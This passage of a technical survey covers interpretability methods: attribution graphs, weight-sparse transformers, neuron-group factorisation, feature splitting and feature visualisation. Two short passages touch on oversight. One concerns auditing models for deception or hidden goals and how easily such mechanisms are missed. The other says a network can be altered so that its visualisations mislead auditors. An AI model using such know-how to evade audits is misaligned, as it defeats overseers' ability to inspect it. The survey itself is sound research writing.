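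Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers usually pushed them to negative values. They suspect this was necessary because the features capture only part of the relevant mechanisms. They also typically tried ending the intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. A successful intervention therefore shows that a group can influence the output in the expected direction, but it does not confirm the exact numbers on the graph's edges.

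In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph was a fairly good guide to which effects were larger. They also disturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The agreement weakened over further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore needs more checking than a short one.

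The graph may also have fewer steps than the model. On a prompt about capitals, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in the layer-by-layer version, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other. If the original model also has this loop, the simpler graph shows the model's computation in the wrong order.

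### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases where the method worked, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The reconstruction error of the largest Haiku transcoder was 21.7%. The unexplained share can be much larger for an unusual prompt. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

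The graphs also do not show why the model attends to a particular word, because they treat attention as fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to the letter B next to 1945, without showing how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

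The graphs also leave out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features lead the model to decline to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. If the model invents a fact about a person whose name it recognises, inactive features may explain why. The researchers had to find these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

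In a safety audit, someone searches a model for signs of deception or hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding a worrying mechanism can be informative, but finding none should change the auditor's view only modestly, because the method could easily have missed one.

### How much depends on the person who groups the nodes

Researchers have to group features because a single feature is often more specific than the concept they have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. A node labelled "say 'during'" would therefore have to combine different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts.

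Lindsey and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their hand-made groups were, and left readers to judge. They also did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features meaning "this is a maths problem". They call the diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

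*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) compared automatic and human grouping on an example from Lindsey and colleagues, a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the original study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to Sacramento, which supports the two-step path.

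Birardi and Paulo used a smaller open model, Gemma 2 2B. They ran it on a few related prompts, recorded where each feature was most active, and applied fixed rules to name and group the features. For example, a feature that was always most active on "Texas" went into the "Texas" group, and one that was active just before "capital" went into the "say capital" group. They sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the graph into eight groups this way, whereas a human had put 21 features into five groups.

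To compare the groupings, they took prompts about the other 49 states and suppressed the groups for the original city, state or capital. They then amplified the matching groups from the Dallas graph and checked whether the answer became Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38, while random features never did. In both cases the suppressed groups came from the automatic method, because no human had grouped the other graphs. Since two very different groupings did about equally well, the test can show that a grouping captures something the model uses, but not which grouping is right.

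The automatic method did not work equally well on other facts:

| Question | Successful changes, grouped features | Successful changes, random features |
|---|---|---|
| State capital | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painter's first name | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each pair of answers, Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. They did the same with the random features, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates are for the best attempt on each pair.

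### Replications and open tools

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for the 9B version. Other groups can avoid much of this work by using shared transcoders and software. Anthropic released an open-source library built by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI can compute a graph from existing transcoders, display it and set features to chosen values. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for working with cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs at larger scale.

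Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the method in a report on the website Neuronpedia. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to a mechanism researchers already knew, so they could check a graph against it.

Later papers keep the general method but change parts of it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) prunes edges until those left account for 95% of the effect on the output, where Ameisen and colleagues used about 98%. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that take images as well as text, and uses separate transcoders for each layer. Even with automatic software, human experts still use their judgement to derive the final circuit from the graph.

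### Models trained with sparse weights

An alternative is to train a model whose own units and connections are easier to read, so that no replacement is needed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They object that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the chosen features instead of the model's real mechanisms. They also note that attribution graphs do not fully explain attention, and that a later extension to attention usually does not yield simple circuits.

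Their other objection is that the connections between learned features are too noisy to read without a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves reported that many of the largest positive weights in their transcoder linked features that were never active together in a large sample of text. These connections probably had no effect in normal use.

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node here is a single unit or channel that reads,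 writes or carries information, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (whose weights are almost all nonzero) that performed equally well on ordinary code. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit explains why the model attends to the opening mark.

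Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose a mark is worth 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, two open brackets average 0.2, so the circuit predicts two closing brackets. With one open bracket the average is 0.1, so it predicts one. But after 40 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.05, so the circuit would wrongly predict one.

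The complete sparse model made this mistake on long lists. It also wrongly predicted two closing brackets when a comment containing unmatched brackets came before a simple list, as the circuit implied it would. These are strong tests because Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict errors on inputs unlike those they had derived it from. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they may count in a similar way, although a different method could fail there too.

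This work also relied on human judgement. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They removed superfluous nodes by hand and, in the bracket circuit, merged some that seemed redundant. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would probably be hard to find without knowing the task. More complex tasks still involved polysemantic nodes. A small circuit that reproduces a behaviour also may not be the only one that can.

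For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but worsened the model's predictions of code. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not yet preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

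They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represents the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single". When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results, from two simple tasks in a four-layer model, show that an interpretable channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that affects the dense model's output.

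*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

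## How overlaps between groups are read

Groups of units in one layer often overlap, and researchers treat the overlap as evidence about how the network organises what it has learned. For example, if the groups for "Saturday" and "Sunday" share many units, those units might represent the weekend. But they might instead be active on almost any text, or the overlap might come from how the researchers formed the groups.

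### Measuring an overlap

Two groups can share units, select the same input features, or have similar-looking images, and each kind of overlap needs its own measure.

The simplest way to measure shared units is to count them. For example, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share one unit. Larger groups tend to share more, so one can divide the count by the number of units in at least one of the two groups. This gives the Jaccard index, which is 1/5 here.

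Counting the units two groups share requires a clear rule for which units belong to each group, and a weighted combination of units often has none. A researcher can set a cut-off, such as keeping only the 100 largest weights, or compare the combinations' directions by cosine similarity, which needs no cut-off. The two methods can give completely different results. If A and B are units, the combinations A + B and A − B contain the same units, so their Jaccard index is 1, but their directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0.

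Intersection over union, the formula NeuroCartography used to compare units, is the usual measure of shared input features. It is the Jaccard index applied to the positions or tokens where each group is active. To measure how similar images look, one can compute a distance between them, such as the earth mover's distance in Testolin and colleagues' study, or ask people to judge.

Groups can overlap in one way without overlapping in others. GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors are separate units that select much the same thing. Units that detect strokes one pixel apart have similar weight images, even if they are never active together. A cat group and a car group may share one polysemantic unit but otherwise select different things.

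### How much overlap chance produces

Two groups that each contain m units picked at random from a layer of n share m²/n units on average, because each of the m units in the first group has an m/n chance of being in the second. The language model GPT-2 Small has 3,072 units in each MLP layer, so two random groups of 100 share about 3.3 on average. Fewer than 1 in 400 such pairs would share ten or more, but 100 groups form 4,950 pairs, so a few pairs would probably share that many by chance.

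The baseline rises quickly with group size. Keeping the 300 largest weights instead of the 100 largest raises it from 3.3 shared units to 29.3. An overlap that appears only after someone loosens the cut-off may therefore be due to chance.

Real groups can overlap more than random draws would, because the same units may be strongly active on nearly all text. If 50 such units end up in every group, any two groups will share at least 50 units. The overlap between unrelated groups from the same analysis is therefore a better baseline than random draws.

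Intersection over union also has a chance level. If two units are each active at a random half of the positions, both are active at about a quarter of them and at least one is active at about three quarters, so the expected value is roughly 0.33. If each is active at a random tenth, the expected value is about 0.05.

### Rival explanations

An overlap well above the baseline still has several possible explanations, which make different predictions:

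| Explanation | Which groups share units | Effect of amplifying only the shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Groups whose inputs have something in common | Promotes what the groups have in common |
| Hierarchy of concepts | Related groups, with closer relatives sharing more | Promotes the broad concept, while units shared by fewer groups promote narrower ones |
| Superposition | Unrelated groups too, especially if their features rarely occur together | Promotes a mixture of unrelated things, or nothing recognisable |
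| The method | Depends on the cut-off, the number of groups or the starting values | No consistent effect |

More than one reading of an overlap can be true. A hierarchy is a kind of shared component, and a layer in superposition could still reuse units more often for related features than for unrelated ones.

The grouping method can force groups to overlap or prevent overlap. If an analysis forms 100 groups of 154 units in a layer of 3,072, each unit belongs to about five groups on average, regardless of how the network works. NeurFlow's joining rule lets a unit appear in several groups, but ordinary clustering puts each unit in exactly one cluster, so the clusters would share no units even if the network used every unit for several purposes.

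### Semi-nonnegative factorisation

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, tested some of these predictions in language models. They recorded the activations of one MLP layer's units on n tokens, arranged them in a matrix A with one row per unit and one column per token, and factorised it:

A ≈ ZY, where no entry of Y is negative

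Each column of Z lists the weight of each unit in one group. Y shows how strongly each group contributes to each token. This is semi-nonnegative factorisation, a variant of NMF that allows negative activations, which many language models can have. Z can therefore have negative entries, but groups can still only be added together.

Suppose a layer has four units, and the columns of Z for two groups are

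Saturday = (3, 2, 0, −1)
Sunday = (3, 0, 2, −1)

A token with a strength of 1 for both groups has activations (6, 2, 2, −2). If we keep only the two largest weights of each group by absolute value, Saturday has units 1 and 2 and Sunday has units 1 and 3, so the two groups share unit 1.

The algorithm starts from random values, then alternates between solving for the Z that best fits the current Y and updating Y with Z fixed. The update multiplies each entry of Y by a nonnegative factor that improves the fit, so no entry becomes negative. At each step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. Shafran and colleagues kept 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and 5% in GPT-2, which has fewer units (5% is about 154 units in GPT-2 Small).

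Y records which tokens each group contributes to, which helps a researcher name the group. Multiplying a column of Z by the layer's output weights gives the direction in which that group changes the residual stream, because an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the stream for each unit, scaled by the unit's activation.

### Testing what the groups detect and promote

For their main tests, Shafran and colleagues factorised activations on only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts. They used 100 to 400 groups per layer.

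In the detection test, GPT-4o-mini described each group from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five on unrelated topics. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the group and any token's activations. They averaged these values over each set and used the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages as the score. For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

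More than three quarters of the groups had a positive score. Overall, they scored about as well as publicly available sparse autoencoders, and better than autoencoders with the same number of features trained on the same sentences. But a group gets a positive score if it responds even slightly more to its own concept than to something unrelated. A group that responded equally to every day of the week could score well as a "Saturday" group, because the unrelated sentences wouldn't mention the other days.

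The steering test amplified each group while the model continued the prompt "I think that". It also steered in the opposite direction, because some groups might suppress their concept. Each direction was tested at seven strengths, with eight continuations per strength, giving 112 continuations per group. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. This penalises groups that express the concept but make the text incoherent. For example, ratings of 2 for concept and 0.5 for fluency give a score of 0.8, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25.

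The groups outscored both kinds of sparse autoencoder in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a method that needs example sentences for each concept and subtracts the average activations on unrelated sentences from the average on the examples. But the absolute scores were low. In Llama 3.1 8B they averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, even though the researchers took the best result over all strengths and both directions. The comparison with the autoencoders trained on the same sentences is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Shafran and colleagues found those autoencoders hard to train with so few features and so little data.

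GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout, but its ratings agreed well with people's on a sample of 50 (rank correlation 0.8). The steering results show that many groups can influence the text in the expected direction, which is a stronger finding than showing that they respond to a concept. Neither test examines the units that groups share.

### Merging groups into broader ones

To look for a hierarchy, Shafran and colleagues factorised the groups themselves. Using 200 sentences about units of time, they started with 400 groups, treated the columns of Z as new data, and factorised them into 200 broader groups, then 100, then 50. In GPT-2 Small, groups for single days merged into groups for the weekend or for the middle and end of the week, which then merged into a group for days in general.

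The tree alone is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses this hierarchy. Reducing 400 groups to 50 forces some to merge, so any data would produce some kind of tree. The merged groups make sense, which is stronger evidence, but the researchers hand-picked the other trees they show, on subjects such as dining and music.

They also ran a broader test on 873 sentences about 50 nouns and their parts or members, such as a car and its tyres. They factorised the activations into 500 groups and then into 200 broader "parents". For each parent with at least two children, they found the ten tokens that each child promoted most when amplified, and counted how many were among the parent's top 50. The parents' top tokens included 46% of the children's in Llama 3.1 8B and 37% in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated groups. The children's top tokens hardly overlapped with each other, so the children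 were not near-copies.

Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the factorisation. But the second factorisation builds each parent by combining groups from the first. If effects on the output roughly add up, a parent will promote some of its children's tokens for that reason alone. The published comparison shows that parents have more in common with their children than with random groups, which the method would tend to produce anyway. A stricter comparison would combine several unrelated groups into an artificial parent and measure how well it covers its children's tokens.

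### The days of the week

The best evidence about shared units comes from the seven groups for the days of the week. To count the overlaps, Shafran and colleagues set the top units of each group to 1 and the rest to 0, which turns Z into a matrix Z̄ of ones and zeros. With groups as columns, the overlaps are the entries of

M = Z̄ᵀZ̄

For the Saturday and Sunday groups in the four-unit example, the columns of Z̄ are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), so M is

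| | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 2 | 1 |
| Sunday | 1 | 2 |

(Shafran and colleagues print the product as Z̄Z̄ᵀ. With groups as columns, that would count how many groups each pair of units has in common, but they describe M as a count of shared units.)

The groups for the days of the week shared many more units with one another than with randomly chosen groups from the same factorisation. Saturday and Sunday shared more units with each other than with the five working days, which also shared more among themselves. This pattern fits a hierarchy, and the low overlap with other groups makes it unlikely that the shared units are active on all text.

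Each entry on the diagonal of M compares a group with itself, so it equals the group's size and is always at least as large as any other entry in its row. High diagonal values therefore don't establish that each day has distinct units of its own, although Shafran and colleagues also infer this from them. High counts between pairs don't establish that any unit belongs to every group either. For example, each pair of the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} shares one unit, but no unit belongs to all three.

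The researchers therefore identified the core units that all seven groups share and the exclusive units that belong to only one. They amplified each set separately in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that", and measured the change in each day's logit, which is its score before softmax:

| Amplified units | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
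| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| Core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

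Amplifying the core units raised every day's logit by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units exclusive to one day raised that day's logit and lowered nearly all the others. For Tuesday, most of the effect came from lowering the others. Its own logit rose by only 0.5, while the logit for Wednesday, the next-best day, fell by 2.2. This 2.7 gain over Wednesday multiplies the odds of Tuesday over Wednesday by about 15.

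Of the 42 effects on other days, 40 are negative. The two exceptions are Thursday's units, which raised Wednesday by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raised Sunday by 0.7. Both are pairs of neighbouring days, which fits earlier research, cited by Shafran and colleagues, that found the days arranged in a circle in GPT-2's activations. But a third of the 42 effects are between neighbours, so two effects picked at random would both be between neighbours about one time in ten.

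The shared units seem to do something that the days have in common. Unrelated features that happened to share units would be unlikely to raise all seven days by similar amounts, and an arbitrary cut-off would not produce exclusive units that each favour the right day.

The table covers only the names of days, so it is less certain what the core units represent. If they raised "January" just as much, they might represent dates in general. If they raised every token equally, they would not change the model's predictions. The experiment supports the core and individual-day levels of the hierarchy, but it did not test the weekend level, because it did not separately amplify the units that only Saturday and Sunday share.

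Another useful test would be to amplify a core and an exclusive set together. Hu's *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* reports a test of this kind on groups of learned features that are active together. Some groups represented concepts, such as countries, and others represented relations, such as "capital city". Amplifying either kind changed the model's answer as expected, and amplifying both together produced answers that reflected both changes.

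### How far the weekday result generalises

Shafran and colleagues chose units of time because of the earlier finding about the circle, and had a language model write sentences covering every day and month. The days are a small, fixed set with a clear order, and they appear in similar sentences. Concepts with less regular relations, such as "justice" and "revenge", might share units in a less orderly way.

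The starting values might also matter. The researchers compared random starting values with two more systematic choices and found similar average scores, such as steering scores of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.47 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B. This shows that different starts produce groups of similar quality, but not that they produce the same groups or the same shared units.

Keeping 10% of the weights instead of 1% lowered the steering score in the same layer from 0.45 to 0.34. It also raises the expected share of units that two random groups have in common from 1% to 10%.

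Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer in their benchmarks, whereas sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features. They leave open whether their method scales to thousands of groups and what finer distinctions it would find. With more groups, "Monday" might split into several narrower groups, and some units that now look exclusive to Monday would become their shared core.

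### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow features in a larger sparse autoencoder replace one broad feature in a smaller one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that broader concept.

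Shafran and colleagues argue that splitting may reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared units, and need not be a by-product of training an autoencoder. The weekday result fits this idea, since a small dictionary could capture the core and a larger one each day. But training also shapes an autoencoder's features and can hide overlaps that should be there.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that a broad feature may fail to activate on inputs it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead, which the paper calls feature absorption. Suppose a feature for "starts with L" should be active on 100 tokens, 20 of which are "lion", and a second feature is active only on "lion". Their intersection over union should be 20/100, or 0.2. After absorption, the first feature is active only on the other 80 tokens, so the intersection over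 union is 0 and the two features look unrelated.

This happens because training rewards the autoencoder for having few active features. Representing "lion" with both the broad "starts with L" feature and the "lion" feature takes two active features, but one is enough if the "lion" feature also carries the information that the word starts with L. Its direction might then be (1, 1), where the first number stands for the letter and the second for the animal, while the broad feature's direction is (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.71, so the directions still show that the features are related, even though the activations don't. Chanin and colleagues found that the problem arises whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy, and that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity does not seem to be enough to solve it.

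*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that, besides dividing broad features into finer ones, larger autoencoders have some features that combine several from smaller autoencoders. A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, broke an "Einstein" feature into several simpler features. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), some features of a larger autoencoder had little in common, in meaning or in activations, with even their closest match in a smaller one. The smaller autoencoder seems to have missed these features.

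Even at a fixed dictionary size, the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting values (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). An overlap between two features is therefore more convincing if it reappears after retraining with different starting values and dictionary sizes.

Neuronpedia lists a "days of the week" feature for GPT-2 Small, from an autoencoder with 24,576 features trained on the residual stream. Its three largest weights are on dimensions 430, 105 and 333. Another feature in the same dictionary is labelled "specific days of the week", but its largest weights are on dimensions 141, 603 and 20. A dictionary twice as large has a "Friday" feature, whose largest weight is again on dimension 430. These overlaps are weak evidence that "Friday" split off from the first feature and that the second is unrelated to both. The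 first feature's top three dimensions make up less than 2% of its total absolute weight, and the remaining 98% could easily reverse that conclusion. Comparing the features' whole directions, or the texts on which they are active, would be more informative.

### A hierarchy without shared units

A study of the language model BERT shows why a hierarchy need not produce shared units. In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) gave BERT short sentences that differed in linguistic features such as tense. Each layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, which they treated as units. They estimated how much each linguistic feature helped predict the difference in a unit's activation between two sentences, then clustered units with similar profiles of estimates.

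In layer 5, four clusters each had one dominant feature: whether the sentence was a question, the type of subject, whether the subject was animate, or tense. The dominant feature was about ten times as important as any other. A fifth cluster collected the remaining units. The clustering method does not allow clusters to share units, so the evidence for separation is the units' strong preference for one feature. From layer 6 onwards, there were only two clusters, one for questions and one for everything else.

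In another set of sentences, Jalouzot and colleagues found nested clusters in layer 7. The sentences separated first by whether the subject was singular or plural, then by sentence structure, and then by verb.

Two units that select unrelated features can produce a nested pattern. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 for questions and 0 for statements, and another has 1 for the past tense and 0 for the present. Plotted on two axes, the four kinds of sentence are at (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1). They form two distant clusters, questions and statements, each with a past and a present half. This looks like a tree with tense below sentence type, but only because the first unit's activations vary more. If the second unit's range were 100 instead of 1, tense would be at the top of the tree, although each unit would select the same feature as before.

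## Whether the image matches what the units respond to

Researchers usually name a unit or group after the inputs that excite it most, as with NeurFlow's "petals" and the groups for the days of the week. Such a name is useful only if it also fits ordinary inputs. One can check this by showing people the pictures the name came from and asking which of two new inputs excites the unit more.

### Why the strongest response can be unrepresentative

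An optimised image combines everything that raises a unit's activation, whether or not those things normally occur together. Suppose fur adds 3 to a unit's activation, and eyes and a downward curve add 2 each. The optimised image will contain all three and produce an activation of 7. If most of the photographs that excite the unit show only fur, someone who has seen the image and looks for eyes will often be wrong about which photographs excite it. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that optimised images also usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so they show the unit in a range that it seldom or never reaches in normal use.

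Real photographs avoid this problem, but the top few show only what activates the unit most strongly. In a collection of a million photographs, the top nine are fewer than one in 100,000. A unit might have an activation of 10 for fire engines and 7 for tomatoes and red cars. All nine photographs might then show fire engines, and a viewer would probably name the unit after them, although it responds to red things in general and the next layer receives the weaker activations too.

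### How a network processes an optimised image

If an optimised image of a cat shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. They chose the output units because each is known to stand for one class. For each unit, they made an optimised image and recorded the activations it produced in every earlier layer.

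They measured how similar two images' activations were by rank correlation, then rescaled the result:

similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_opt is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that the optimised image for the cat class resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and 0 means that it resembles one no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

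The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because an optimised image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But the low values continued into layers that researchers describe as responding to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble the animal.

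Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. This is fair as a claim about how the network reaches its output, but it is less clear that the images are wrong about the output unit itself. Photographs of one class share typical backgrounds and layouts, which an optimised image may leave out. This would lower its similarity to them even if it showed the decisive feature correctly. The test also covered only output units. An image made for a unit in an early layer passes through fewer layers and might do better or worse.

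Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its optimised images are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise auditors not to rely on these images when somebody else trained the model.

### What an optimised image can guarantee

A better optimiser would not solve the whole problem, because even a perfect one finds only the input with the highest activation. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this reveals little about the activations for other inputs. They analysed how well a user could predict the activation for any other input if given the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and the values of those activations.

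The user can always guess the midpoint between the two activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. For most kinds of function, no cleverer method is guaranteed to do better. Whatever rule the user follows, some function has exactly the same two optimised images and makes the rule fail on some input by at least

(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

An example with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Take two units that compute weighted sums:

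f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so their optimised images are identical. But for the image (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A user who sees only the optimised images cannot tell whether the activation for (1, 0) will be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

That last question is the easiest of the three that Geirhos and colleagues considered. The others were whether the user can predict the activation exactly and whether the user can predict it to within a given error. The answer to the easiest one depends on what the user already knows about the unit:

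| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user always tell which extreme a new input is closer to? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained neural network | No |
| It is piecewise linear, like any unit in a ReLU network | No |
| It never decreases when an input increases | No |
| It is convex | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No |
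| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes |

The result for linear units depends on how one limits the input. If one fixes the image's overall magnitude instead of each pixel's range, as Erhan and colleagues did, the optimised image of a linear unit is its weight image. The images for f and g would then differ, and together with the two activations they would determine each unit completely. This doesn't solve the problem for units in deeper layers, which are not linear.

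The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not establish how often the units of real networks behave like the troublesome functions in the proof. Those functions may be unlike any that training produces, and a user who also sees the unit's activations on many ordinary inputs can exclude most of them. Experiments are needed to determine how useful the images are in practice.

### Whether people can predict a unit's response

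The main experiments on optimised images, from 2020 to 2023, used the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert or adaptations of it, so they do not show how well newer kinds of image would do.

The first was by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's range, and chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly. In some trials the eighteen reference images were optimised, and in others they were photographs.

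The ten participants in the main experiment were right in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. With no reference images, participants scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A person who knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2. By this measure, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

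A second experiment with 23 people gave a wider gap, 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay participants, and units that researchers had picked as especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones. When participants saw a single strongly activating image and no others, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and about 65% for an optimised image. Papers that print one optimised image per unit therefore use the least informative format tested.

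The test may favour photographs, because the participants had to match them with other photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that explanations are meant to describe how units behave on natural inputs. That justifies the choice of test, but a participant can match two photographs of monkeys without knowing what the unit responds to in a monkey.

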